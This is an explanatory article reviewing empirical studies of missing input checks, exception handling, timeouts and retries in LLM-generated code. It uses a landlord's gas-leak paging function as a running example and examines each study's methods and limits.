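# Empirical evidence on missing error handling, timeouts and retries in LLM-generated code

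## What does it mean for code to lack error handling, timeouts or retries?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Such a program can work when someone first tries it and still fail later, when a form arrives half empty, a server goes down or a reply comes late. A *robustness defect* is a fault that appears only when inputs, services or timing differ from the expected case. Researchers look for these defects in experiments and in pull requests. In an experiment, the model often gets a *plain prompt*, which describes the task with no mention of failures or robustness. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review before a project merges it.

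A plain prompt might produce a Python function like the one below, which handles repair requests for a landlord. If a tenant reports a gas leak, the function pages the on-call staff (sends an urgent alert to their phones). All other requests go into the ordinary queue.

```python
import requests

ONCALL_URL = "https://paging.example.com/v1/pages"

def handle_repair_request(request):
    text = request["description"].lower()
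    if "gas" in text and "leak" in text:
        requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json={
            "summary": "Gas leak reported",
            "address": request["address"],
        })
        return "paged"
    return "queued"
```

The function has one test, which replaces the network call with a stand-in that records messages. It calls the function with a request that reads "Gas leak in kitchen" and an address, then checks that exactly one page was sent. The test passes even though six things are missing.

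### What goes wrong at run time

The function has no *input check*, a condition that tests whether a value is present and acceptable before the code uses it. If the web form sends no description, Python stops at the first line of the function with an error, and no page goes out. An empty address is worse because it raises no error. The function sends the page and returns "paged", but the engineer who receives it can't tell where the gas is leaking.

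Python signals a failed operation with an exception, which stops the function and passes up through its callers until some code catches it. *Exception handling* is code that runs when an operation signals an error, in Python a try/except block. The function here sends the page with Requests, a popular library for sending messages over the web. According to Requests' *Quickstart*, a refused connection or a failed address lookup raises a ConnectionError, which this function doesn't catch. If the paging server replies with HTTP 500, the code for an internal fault, Requests raises nothing unless the programmer also calls `raise_for_status()`, so the function returns "paged" although nobody has been alerted. Adding a try/except block with an empty handler can hide the other failures too, because it produces a *swallowed exception*, an error that the code catches but neither acts on nor reports.

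A *timeout* is a limit on how long a program waits for an operation to finish. The Requests library sets none by default, so a call to a paging server that accepts the connection but never replies becomes an *unbounded wait*, which has no time limit. The program raises no exception and logs nothing, and if one process handles the repair requests in turn, every later request waits behind the stuck one. A developer reports in *How to Patch Requests to Have a Default Timeout* (adamj.eu, 2022) that outages on remote servers made one client's background tasks take 45 minutes instead of 4.5 seconds because the calls had no timeout. Adding `timeout=5` to the call turns the wait into an exception, which then needs its own handler. The five-second limit applies to each period in which no data arrives, not to the whole exchange, so a server that sends one byte every four seconds can hold the program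 for much longer.

Many network failures pass within moments. A *retry* is a repeated attempt at an operation that failed, ideally limited in number and spaced in time. Without one, a fault lasting a second loses the page for good. Retries can also make an overload worse. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of five services with three tries at each level. When the database at the end of the chain begins to fail, the tries multiply to 3⁵, so it receives 243 times its normal load. The usual remedy is backoff, a wait that grows after each failure, plus jitter, a random addition to the wait that keeps many clients from retrying at the same instant. In a small simulation of a slowed service in Mohammad's *Resilient Microservices* (2025), 17% of requests ended in error with backoff alone, and 6% did when jitter was added. The exact figures may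 not hold beyond this one 60-second setup, but the improvement agrees with Amazon's advice.

Retrying can page the engineer twice, because a program whose request times out cannot tell whether the page went out. The server may have alerted the engineer and then lost the connection before replying. An operation is *idempotent* if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, lists POST, the type of request used here, among those not guaranteed to be idempotent, so the paging service has to prevent duplicates. PagerDuty, a company that alerts on-call staff, describes a way to do this in *Event Management*. The sender can attach a key to each event, and a second event with the same key joins the incident already open, while events without a key each open a new one. For a gas leak, two pages are a nuisance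 and no page could be a disaster, so a programmer forced to choose should retry anyway. For payments, the duplicate is the greater risk. Writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Jena rules out duplicate records of any money transfer.

Apart from the input check, which belongs at the top of the original function, these repairs fit into one short helper:

```python
import random, time

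def send_page(payload, request_id):
    message = {**payload, "dedup_key": f"repair-{request_id}"}
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            reply = requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message, timeout=5)
            reply.raise_for_status()
            return True
        except requests.exceptions.RequestException:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt + random.random())
    return False
```

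The key stays the same across all three attempts because a new key each time would defeat its purpose. The helper relies on the paging service supporting such keys, and it needlessly retries errors that retrying can't fix, such as a wrong password. After three failures it returns `False`, and someone has to decide what the program should do next.

### The rule behind the page

The sixth missing item is a second way to reach a person, such as a text message to a supervisor or an automated call to a staffed control room. Without one, the tenant's report may sit in a log until somebody happens to read it. A paging service covers only part of this gap. According to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, an incident that nobody acknowledges moves to the next person after a set time, 30 minutes by default, and the company recommends at least two levels. But the timer starts only when PagerDuty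 receives the event, so a message that never leaves the landlord's server is not escalated.

*Escalation logic* is code that brings an urgent case or an unresolved failure to a person or a higher-priority channel. The function already contains a little of it, in the line that looks for "gas" and "leak". Unlike the other five items, escalation logic depends on knowing what the program is for. A competent programmer could add input checks, exception handling, a timeout, limited retries and protection against duplicates without knowing what a gas leak is, and would add much the same to a program that fetches football scores. Only the settings would vary, since a five-second timeout may suit one server and not another. The programmer could also build a second route using general practice, but would need a rule from outside the code to establish that a gas leak is urgent, that a patch of mould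 above the shower usually is not, and whom to contact at night.

For a social landlord in England, much of the rule is public. The regulations commonly called Awaab's Law have applied since 27 October 2025. The government's guidance on them, *Awaab’s Law* (2025), gives landlords 24 hours from becoming aware of an emergency hazard to investigate it and make it safe. A tenant's report can make the landlord aware, so the 24 hours would presumably run while the program hangs. Triage guidance from the housing ministry (MHCLG), *Awaab’s Law* (2026), classes the risk of a gas explosion as an emergency in every case and says anyone who smells gas should contact the National Gas Helpline immediately.

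The function breaks that rule even when every network call succeeds. If a tenant writes "I can smell gas in the hall", the request goes into the ordinary queue because it doesn't contain the word "leak". The code also never contacts the helpline or tells the tenant to do so. Classifying other hazards takes more than a better list of words. In the ministry's worked examples, widespread mould is an emergency where it has affected a child's asthma, but a less urgent "significant" hazard where two adults report no particular vulnerability. Whether a model that leaves out timeouts also tends to leave out such rules is a separate question.

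### When absence is not a defect

A reader who sees only `handle_repair_request` can tell that code is absent. Whether the absence is a defect depends on what surrounds the function.

A function with no timeout or retry of its own may get both from the code that calls it. Tip (2026), in *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code*, starts from a few lines of JavaScript that call a language model with no timeout or retry, so one hung reply stalls a whole batch. Tip fixes this by wrapping those lines, unchanged, in other functions. The expression `withRetry(withTimeout(fetch, 1_000), 3)` allows three attempts of one second each. Anyone who inspected only the inner function would wrongly conclude that the program lacks a timeout and retries.

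A library may also supply the missing timeout or retries. If the programmer replaced Requests with HTTPX, a similar library, the paging call would raise an exception after five seconds without network activity, even though the word "timeout" appears nowhere in the function. Every client in one of AWS's software kits for its cloud services automatically retries after temporary errors. Timeouts and retries can also be outside the program, in the software that carries traffic between services, though Mohammad warns that such hidden retries can mask bugs.

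Leaving out a retry is sometimes the correct choice. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* includes retrying calls that are not idempotent and retrying at several layers of the same system in its list of common mistakes. If the code that calls `handle_repair_request` already tries three times, adding a three-attempt loop inside the function can result in up to nine attempts.

The missing timeout is harder to excuse. A try/except block in the caller doesn't help, because a hanging call raises no exception to catch. The call keeps waiting unless something outside the function cuts the connection.

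### How researchers look for omissions

*Static analysis* means examining the text or structure of code without running it. Pylint, a checking tool for Python, has a rule called *missing-timeout / W3101* that flags a `requests.post` call with no timeout, like the one in the gas-leak function. Datadog's *no timeout was given on call to external resource* is a similar commercial rule. It refers to MITRE's *CWE-1088*, an entry in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. The entry covers code that calls a remote resource and waits for a response with no timeout or an infinite one. These checkers are practical to run on very large amounts of code, but they are prone to the mistake described above, because a rule that examines a single call misses a timeout set in another layer.

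Another method compares generated code with a *reference implementation*, a human-written solution to the same task, and counts a check as missing if the reference has it and the generated code doesn't. The method's accuracy is limited by how well the human judged which checks the task needed.

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing failures while code runs to see how it behaves. For the paging function, a researcher could build a stand-in server that refuses the connection, accepts it but never answers, or alerts the engineer and then drops the reply. This method comes closest to observing a defect directly, but it takes more work because someone has to choose the failures and build a setting in which the code can run. The function's one existing test doesn't inject any failures, and ordinary tests often don't either.

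### How much harm bad error handling does

The evidence on real damage comes from software that people wrote. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems for storing and processing data. They called 48 of them catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software correctly signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly. The same was true of 25% of the other 150 failures.

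The 92% is a share of failures that had already happened, so it does not give the chance that a badly handled error will bring a system down. The study's method could not show how many errors the same systems had handled well. The systems were also large clusters of machines, very different from a repair desk's software.

The handlers were almost always present. Yuan and colleagues found only one case in which the developers had not checked for the error. They attribute this partly to the Java compiler, which forces programmers to write a handler for many kinds of exception; four of the five systems were in Java. Python has no such requirement, so a programmer or a model can leave the handler out. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures they studied, the handler was empty or only wrote a line to a log. One such handler, in the database HBase, logged "split failed" while a table lost its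 data, and the developers fixed it by adding a retry. In another case, the handler contained a log line and a "TODO" comment, and it left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines.

Mistakes this simple are easy to search for. Yuan and colleagues built a static checker for three of the patterns and ran it on nine production systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, of which developers had fixed or confirmed 143 by publication.

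## How often does generated code leave out checks on its inputs?

No study has produced a rate that holds across models and kinds of program. In the most direct estimate, between 35% and 43% of the Java functions written by four small open models from about 2024 scored as less robust than human-written versions of the same functions. Studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they start from programs that had already crashed or from security scanner warnings, so they don't measure the share of programs that lack a needed check.

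### Generated Java beside human-written Java

The estimate comes from a 2025 study by the team that built RobGen, a tool that adds missing checks to generated code. The team tested four models on the 230 Java tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) meant to resemble ordinary project work. In each task, a model receives a description of a function, its first line and some surrounding code, and has to write the rest of the function. Each task also has a reference implementation. The models were two sizes of DeepSeekCoder, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion.

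In the first version of the paper, 43% of the outputs that compiled scored as less robust than the reference, 43% as equally robust and 14% as more robust. The revised version puts the less robust share at 35.2%. This change of about eight points is a good reason to treat the figure as approximate.

The scores come from an index called RRI:

RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1

A is the set of conditions in the generated function, and B is the set in the reference. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as `child == null`. Vertical bars denote the size of a set, so |A ∩ B| is the number of conditions the two functions share and |A \ B| is the number that only the generated function has. α is the weight given to those extra conditions. A score of zero means the two functions are equally robust, and a negative score means the generated function is less robust.

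With α = 1, an extra condition counts as much as a shared one. Every condition in A is either in B or not in B, so the two counts in the numerator add up to |A|, and the index becomes

RRI = |A| / |B| − 1

That is a comparison of two totals. It doesn't matter any more whether the generated function tests for the right things.

Suppose a programmer wrote a reference version of the repair-request function that rejects a request under any of three conditions: the description is missing, the address is missing, or the address is blank. Three generated versions might score as follows.

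| Conditions in the generated version | Shared | Extra | RRI, α = 1 | RRI, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description missing | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Description missing; description over 500 characters; tenant's name missing | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Description over 500 characters; tenant's name missing; phone number missing; no photo attached | 0 | 4 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

With α = 1, the version in the middle row counts as equal to the human-written reference, though it would still page an engineer to a blank address. The version in the bottom row counts as more robust than the reference, though it has none of the reference's checks. In Java it would crash when it tried to measure the length of a missing description. Lowering α to 0.5 corrects both scores, but two irrelevant checks could still make up for each missing one.

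RRI can be rearranged as (αe − m)/|B|, where m is the number of the reference's conditions that the generated function lacks and e is the number of extra conditions it has. With α = 1, the score is negative only when m exceeds e, so every function in the less robust group lacks at least one condition that the human wrote. Functions in the other two groups may lack some as well. The 35% or 43% is therefore a minimum for the share of functions that lack at least one of the reference's conditions.

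The share of functions with a defect could be lower than this figure. Some of the conditions the human wrote are part of the task's ordinary logic, and the calling code may already guarantee others. A generated function can also do the same job with fewer conditions. For example, Apache Commons, a widely used Java library, has a function called `isBlank` that is true for both missing and blank text. A version of the repair-request function that used it on the address would need two conditions where the reference has three, so it would score −0.33 even though it left nothing out.

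### What the annotators found

The RobGen team supplemented the index with a manual review. They took 437 outputs that scored below the reference, including some that failed to compile for trivial reasons, and dropped those that did not do the task at all. Two team members then read the remaining 400 and labelled what was wrong with each, comparing conditions by meaning rather than wording.

Over 90% of the problems were missing conditions. The most common was a missing check for null, Java's marker for an absent value. Nearly all the rest were missing tests for particular values, such as an array length of zero, for numbers outside a permitted range, or for the state of a true-or-false variable. Incorrect conditions and missing exception handlers were much rarer.

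This reading is stronger evidence than the index alone, since people confirmed that particular checks were absent. The 90% is less impressive because the functions they read were selected using the index. With α = 1, annotators saw only functions with fewer conditions than the reference, so missing conditions were bound to dominate. They would never have seen a function with the usual number of conditions but no exception handling, so the finding that missing handlers are rare is weak evidence about how often generated code omits them in general.

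About 70% of the problems were on the first line of the function, where programmers usually put checks on inputs. The share ranged from 61.3% for the larger Qwen model to 75.0% for the smaller DeepSeek model. These figures are inflated because the annotators recorded only the earliest problem in each function. If a function lacked a null check at the top and a range check ten lines later, they recorded only the missing null check. The gas-leak function still fits the pattern, since its first line fails when the description is missing.

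### How close the models came to writing "if"

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and in these experiments the software always took the highest-scoring token. The RobGen team could therefore use the scores to see how close the model had come to starting a condition in places where a needed one was missing.

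The researchers examined 250 functions in this way. The first version of the paper reports that "if" was among the model's top three tokens in 69% of cases, while the revised version reports 63%. For the smaller Qwen model, "if" ranked second in 50.0% of cases and third in 31.7%. For the larger DeepSeek model, it ranked second in 43.6% and third in 29.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models implicitly recognise where a check belongs and that the rule for choosing tokens discards it.

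Many lines of Java begin with "if", so the token may rank near the top at the start of almost any line, whether or not a check is needed there. The ranking analysis can't rule out this alternative explanation because it covered only places where a check was missing, with no comparison to places where none was needed.

### Two repairs and their gains

RobGen began as a pair of repairs that need no retraining. RobGen-Adj works while the model is writing. Whenever "if" is among the top three tokens, it raises that token's logit:

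new logit = old logit + Δ × (rank − 1)

The team set Δ for each model high enough to close 90% of the gaps they had measured. For the larger DeepSeek model, Δ was 2.11, so a second-placed "if" gained 2.11 and a third-placed one gained 4.22. The model then completes the condition by itself.

RobGen-Ins runs after the function is finished. If the first line contains no "if", the tool inserts one there and has the model complete the condition using the code before and after it. The tool keeps the first complete block unless it fails a set of validity rules. In the revised paper, a checker decides line by line whether to adjust the logits.

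The first version of the paper reported that RobGen cut the proportion of less robust code by 20%, but the revised version reports 10%. For the smaller DeepSeek model, RobGen-Adj alone lowered the share of code scoring below the reference from 56.5% to 35.7%.

However, a tool that inserts conditions was almost certain to gain on an index that rises with the number of conditions. The smaller Qwen model wrote 1.97 conditions per function without RobGen-Adj and 5.40 with it, compared with 2.03 in the reference code. A separate score for how closely its conditions resembled the reference's rose only from 0.42 to 0.50, so many of the added conditions were probably not checks that the human had thought necessary. The increase also supports the more mundane explanation of the token ranks, at least for this model. RobGen-Adj acts only where "if" already ranks in the top three, and there were evidently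 many such places where the reference had no condition.

Results were mixed on tests of whether the code works, which are a more independent measure. The smaller DeepSeek model solved 37.4% of tasks at the first attempt with both repairs, up from 34.4%. With RobGen-Adj, the share rose from 45.7% to 47.8% for the larger DeepSeek model but fell from 39.1% to 37.0% for the smaller Qwen model. RobGen-Ins lowered it by 2.6 points for StarCoder2, a fifth model that the team added for this experiment. The revised version of the tool had the highest average of the methods compared, 43.57%, and took about a third more time.

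The team also added instructions to the prompt to validate inputs, check boundaries and handle errors. The smaller DeepSeek model's count increased from 1.37 to 1.69 conditions per function, StarCoder2's count did not change, and the smaller Qwen model wrote slightly fewer conditions. Models this small are poor at following instructions, so the result probably doesn't apply to the much larger models that programmers now use.

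### Missing checks among programs that crashed

Another way to find omissions is to sort failed programs by cause. A 2024 taxonomy did this by hand for 333 bugs and included a "missing corner case" class for code that handles the usual inputs but fails on an unusual one. It covered one language, 230 tasks and three models that have long been superseded. It is now useful mainly as early evidence that this omission was common enough to need its own category.

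The largest study of this kind is by Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*. They gathered 86,726 programs that either failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models for 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight GPT-oss:120b. Of the errors, 52,669 appeared at compilation. These were mostly missing imports and mismatched types, which a compiler reports before anyone runs the program, so they are not robustness defects. The other 34,057 appeared at run time, while the program was working through test inputs. With a plain prompt, the main run-time errors were distributed like this:

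| Run-time error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside the bounds of a list or memory block | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Wrong assumption about the input's format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Number too large for its type | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Runaway recursion | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Use of a null value | 2.6% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

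Out-of-bounds access means trying to access an item at a position that doesn't exist. In one of the Java examples, a loop reads the item two places before position `i`. When `i` is 1, the program tries to read position −1 and stops. Checking that `i` is at least 2 would have prevented this.

Errors from null values are rare in these contest programs, although missing null checks ranked first in the RobGen study. The two results are compatible because contest programs read numbers and text in a format that the problem specifies, so they seldom receive a null, and the RobGen annotators recorded a missing check whether or not it had caused an error.

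GPT-4.1-mini, an LLM, assigned the error labels. On hand-labelled samples of run-time errors, its labels matched the human ones 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. It tended to label a crash "out of bounds" when the crash left little information. Nogueira and colleagues describe a correction for labelling errors that multiplies each count by the classifier's precision and divides it by its recall. For C++, this lowers the out-of-bounds share from 60% to about 48%, which is still the largest class by a wide margin.

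After a failure, each model received the error and had up to two more attempts. The models fully repaired only about 4.5% of out-of-bounds errors, meaning the new program passed every test. In roughly two thirds of cases the new program still crashed or no longer compiled, and in the remaining 28% it ran but gave a wrong answer. Repair rates for the other common run-time errors were also low, from 3.6% to 9.9%, while the models fully repaired 12.4% of missing imports. Full repair is a demanding standard, because a model that adds the right boundary check but has misunderstood the problem still fails. But the 28% is worrying because a wrong answer is more likely than a crash to go unnoticed.

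Asking the models to reason step by step before writing code made little difference. In Java, the share of out-of-bounds errors fell by 2.7 percentage points, but the total number of run-time errors rose by 39, to 4,090.

The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-oss:120b, the most recent of the seven, produced 132 Java run-time errors with the plain prompt, while Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters produced 924 on the same problems. Out-of-bounds access made up a similar share of the errors for both models, 41.7% and 49.8% respectively. The newer and larger model made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often. A list of common error types can therefore stay accurate after the error rates are out of date.

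Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, and programs that exceeded the contest's time limit, because neither failure can be explained from an error message. (The time limit applies to the whole program, not to waiting for a remote service.) This exclusion hides many missing checks, and more in some languages than in others. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines that would stop a Java program, so the same wrong assumption about the input can produce a crash in Java and a wrong answer in C. The 1.2% for C therefore doesn't show that the models read input more carefully in C. Likewise, a Rust program stops when a number grows too large for its type, at least in debug mode, while programs in the other three languages normally continue with a corrupted value.

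Input to contest problems is also guaranteed to be valid, so a program that would accept a negative age or an empty address can pass every test and never enter the collection. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that generated code often omits basic input validation, and their data show many failures at the edges of valid input. The landlord's web form needs to reject bad input, and the data cannot show how often the models would have failed to do that.

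### Improper input validation as a security weakness

Bad input is a central concern in security research, and the CWE list covers failures to check it under CWE-20, improper input validation. The newest figures come from *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models ten partly written web programs, each designed around a known weakness such as unsafe file uploads, and asked for the missing part in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5. Each model completed each program ten times in each language, which produced 2,000 programs in total. The researchers scanned these with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and one author checked the findings by hand.

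CWE-20 (improper input validation) was the most frequent weakness overall, making up 44.3% of the weaknesses found in JavaScript and 42.7% of those in Java. These are shares of findings, so they don't mean that 44% of the JavaScript programs lacked validation. For GPT-5, 90% of the JavaScript samples had at least one weakness of any kind, as did 70% of the Java, 63% of the Python and 40% of the Go. The researchers chose the tasks to provoke weaknesses, so the rates for everyday code are likely to be lower.

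In these results, CodeQL applies the CWE-20 label to user data that reaches an outside library without enough cleaning, which is quite different from a missing null check. One flagged example is a Java program by o4-mini that removes an email address from a mailing list. The program rejects a request if the address is missing or empty, but CodeQL flagged the later line that passes the address to the database. That line uses a parameterised query, which keeps the user's text separate from the database command and is the standard defence against malicious input. The program never checks that the text looks like an email address, as a stricter programmer would. But if somebody typed nonsense, the database would find no match and the program would reply that it could not find the email.

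The RobGen annotators would probably have accepted that program's null check, and the scanner would not flag a function that crashes on a missing value without passing it anywhere. Because the two measures overlap so little, agreement or disagreement between them would mean very little. CWE-20 was not among the main findings in Python or Go. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that such differences between languages come from patterns in the public code the models learned from, but the scanner's rules for each language may also explain part of them.

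The researchers also tested whether instructions help, using much stronger models than the RobGen team had. One prompt, which listed security practices starting with input validation, cut the total severity of all weaknesses by between 40% and 50%, averaged over the four languages. In Java the cut was only 24% to 40%, depending on the model. CWE-20 was among the hardest weaknesses to remove. Attempts to fix other weaknesses often introduced new cases of it, frequently in code that the model had added to clean or validate the input. A plausible reason is that validation code often passes the user's text to another library function, which gives the scanner one more place to flag. If so, CWE-20 findings can increase even when the code contains more checks.

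Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, worked better. It cut total severity by 76% to 83% in the four models that the researchers could fine-tune. However, they trained the models on secure completions of the same ten partly written programs they used for testing, so much of the gain may come from the answers being in the training data.

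## How often does it leave out exception handling, or handle errors badly?

In 2023, reviewers found incomplete exception handling in 88% of the Java programs ChatGPT wrote for one study. Their standard was so strict that professional developers also failed it on most attempts. Newer studies instead either count ignored errors and empty handlers in code written by models from 2024 or earlier, or test how well a model writes error handling on request.

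### ChatGPT's Java in 2023

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *From Misuse to Mastery*, chose 92 Java tasks from Tutorialspoint, a programming tutorial site, whose solutions might raise an exception. They gave each task to ChatGPT as a plain prompt. Two of the authors, both with more than five years of Java experience, then checked the programs against Java's official documentation, which lists the exceptions each library method can raise. If a program left any of these unhandled, they labelled it incomplete.

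By that standard, 81 of the 92 programs were incomplete. Another four handled the wrong exception, five misused try/catch, and two passed. Each program received only one label, and "incomplete" took priority, so some of the 81 may also contain wrong handlers.

The researchers then tried adding more and more information to the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Incomplete | Wrong exception | Misused try/catch | Good practice |
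|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A general reminder about exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| The name of each exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| Each exception and the condition that triggers it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The general reminder reduced the number of incomplete programs by more than half, but most of the programs that were no longer incomplete had bad handlers instead. ChatGPT did well only when the prompt contained nearly all of the answer.

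Ren and colleagues automated the last row by chaining prompts. ChatGPT writes a method and lists the library calls in it. Software looks up the exceptions for those calls in a database built from the documentation, and further prompts check whether the code handles each one. ChatGPT rewrites the method until these checks find no unhandled exceptions. The team ran this on 3,079 new tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 90% took ten rounds or fewer. In a sample of 384, the two reviewers passed 56 programs written without the chain and 380 written with it.

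Automatic tests showed a much smaller gain. EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java, found 31 bugs in a sample of 384 ordinary ChatGPT programs and 13 in the chained versions, whereas the reviewers had marked 328 of the ordinary programs as failing. The reviewers were also judging their own method, which gave ChatGPT the same documentation used to define a good program.

The reviewers' examples help explain the gap. One task was to swap two elements of a Vector, a kind of list. ChatGPT's code caught `IndexOutOfBoundsException`, and the reviewers marked the handler as wrong because the documentation names `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`. But the handler would have worked, because `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` is a special case of `IndexOutOfBoundsException` and a Java handler for a general class also catches its special cases. The version they preferred checks the position and throws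 `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` if it is out of range, which the Vector would have done anyway.

The standard is demanding. In a small user study, four developers from an IT company each attempted six of the tasks with no generated code to consult, and only 7 of their 24 attempts passed. The 88% figure is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely wrote explicit checks for everything in the documentation, but we can't infer much from it about how many of the programs would have failed in use.

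### Misused Java libraries

Zhong and Wang (2024), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, tested models from the same period on the RobustAPI benchmark. It has 1,208 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The questions cover 18 Java APIs (the sets of functions that libraries offer to programmers) for jobs such as writing files and querying databases. The benchmark also has 41 rules for using these APIs properly. Depending on the rule, code may need a check before a call, a later call such as closing a file, or a try/catch block, so missing exception handling is only part of what the benchmark counts as misuse.

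The checker first turns each answer into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program fit together. It walks through the tree, lists the calls and control structures in order, and reports misuse if the list doesn't match the rule. These are the misuse rates among answers that compiled:

| Model | No example in the prompt | Unrelated example | Correct use of the same API |
|---|---|---|---|
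| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 68.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 70.4% | 54.4% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 45.7% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7.3% | 61.4% | 64.5% |

The paper's headline misuse rate for GPT-4, 62%, is a share of all the questions, including those for which it produced no usable code. Llama 2's rate was only 7.3% because just 9% of its answers compiled. With an unrelated example to show the expected format, 80% compiled and the misuse rate rose to 61.4%.

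Adding the usage rules to the prompt in plain English didn't help GPT-3.5, whose rate was 65.0% with them. This seems to contradict the success of the detailed prompts in the table from Ren and colleagues. The difference may be that those prompts named the exact calls in a program ChatGPT had already written, while the RobustAPI rules were general advice given in advance.

The bigger problem is that Zhong and Wang kept a question only if its human answer on Stack Overflow contained misuse. They did this so that the benchmark would cover things people get wrong, but it means the human misuse rate on these 1,208 questions is 100%. GPT-4's 62% therefore can't be compared with the 31% of code examples in Stack Overflow answers that an earlier study, which they cite, found to contain misuse. The rates show that the models often failed where people had failed, and the rate for ordinary questions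 could be much lower.

The checker can also accept code that handles errors badly. In an example that Zhong and Wang present as correct, GPT-3.5's code writes text to a file inside a try block, and the catch block prints the error and carries on. That handler runs if the file can't be opened. But PrintWriter, the class the code uses to write the text, raises no exception when a write fails, for instance because the disk is full, so the program would finish as if it had saved the text.

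### No handler, the wrong handler and the swallowed exception

Missing and bad error handling can take three forms, with different effects. Each function below tries to send the gas-leak page from the landlord's program when the paging server is refusing connections.

The first function has no handler:

```python
def send_alert(message):
    requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message, timeout=5)
    return "paged"
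```

If no caller catches the exception, the program stops with an error message.

The second has a handler for the wrong error:

```python
def send_alert(message):
    try:
        requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message, timeout=5)
    except ConnectionError:
        call_control_room(message)
        return "control room called"
    return "paged"
```

This handler looks careful but never runs, so nobody calls the control room. `ConnectionError` here is Python's built-in exception, while Requests raises a different one with the same name, which the programmer would have to write as `requests.exceptions.ConnectionError`. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) describes a related mistake that Pylint can catch, in which the programmer joins two exceptions with "or" in an `except` line. The code runs normally but catches only the first exception.

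The third swallows the exception:

```python
def send_alert(message):
    try:
        requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message, timeout=5)
    except requests.exceptions.RequestException:
        pass
    return "paged"
```

In Python, `pass` means "do nothing". The function returns "paged", and the rest of the program treats the leak as reported.

Counting try/except blocks is an easy way to measure error handling, and it would give these functions scores of zero, one and one. The count depends on whether the keywords are present, not on whether the code beneath them handles the exception well or swallows it. The third function, which swallows the exception, therefore scores the same as one that alerts the control room, and higher than the first function, which at least produces an error that somebody may notice.

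The count can also include blocks that have nothing to do with failures. Python programmers often use try/except for ordinary decisions, such as checking whether a word is in a list of month names. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) reports that one method in DateUtil, a library for working with dates, raised an exception in 96% of its calls. A rate of error handling, such as the 16% reported for construction-safety scripts, is hard to interpret without knowing what the handlers do.

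### Unchecked results in C and C++

C has no exceptions. A function that fails usually returns a special value, which the calling code has to check for. Much C++ code uses the same functions. If the check is missing, the program continues as though the call had worked, so the effect is closer to a swallowed exception than to a missing handler. This weakness is listed as CWE-252, unchecked return value.

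Poor error handling was the most common weakness that CodeQL found in the programs Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) collected for *LLM-CSEC*. They wrote 84 prompts based on the CWE list's weaknesses for C and C++, and ran them on ten models. The paper is from late 2025, but the models are older and mostly small. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt twice, once when told it was "a helpful assistant" and once when told it was good at writing secure code.

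CodeQL flagged 241 unchecked return values in the programs the ten models wrote with the ordinary instruction, including 44 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 40 from Microsoft's Phi-3 and 38 from Gemini. The security instruction reduced the total to 181. Phi-3's count fell to 10, but the counts for CodeLlama, Codestral and CodeGemma, which all specialise in code, rose slightly.

These are counts of flagged lines, and one program can contain several. GPT-3.5 Turbo had weaknesses of any kind in 28 of its 84 programs, so CodeQL detected an unchecked return value in at most a third of them. CodeQL also skipped programs that didn't compile, which makes the weakest models look better than they are. Llama 2's low counts, six findings without the security instruction and none with it, are partly a result of this. With the instruction, it produced code for only 62 of the 84 prompts.

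Shahid and colleagues list almost identical counts for CWE-253, incorrect check of a return value. The counts are so close that CodeQL probably attached both labels to the same lines, in which case adding the counts would include the same problems twice.

### Empty and generic handlers on GitHub

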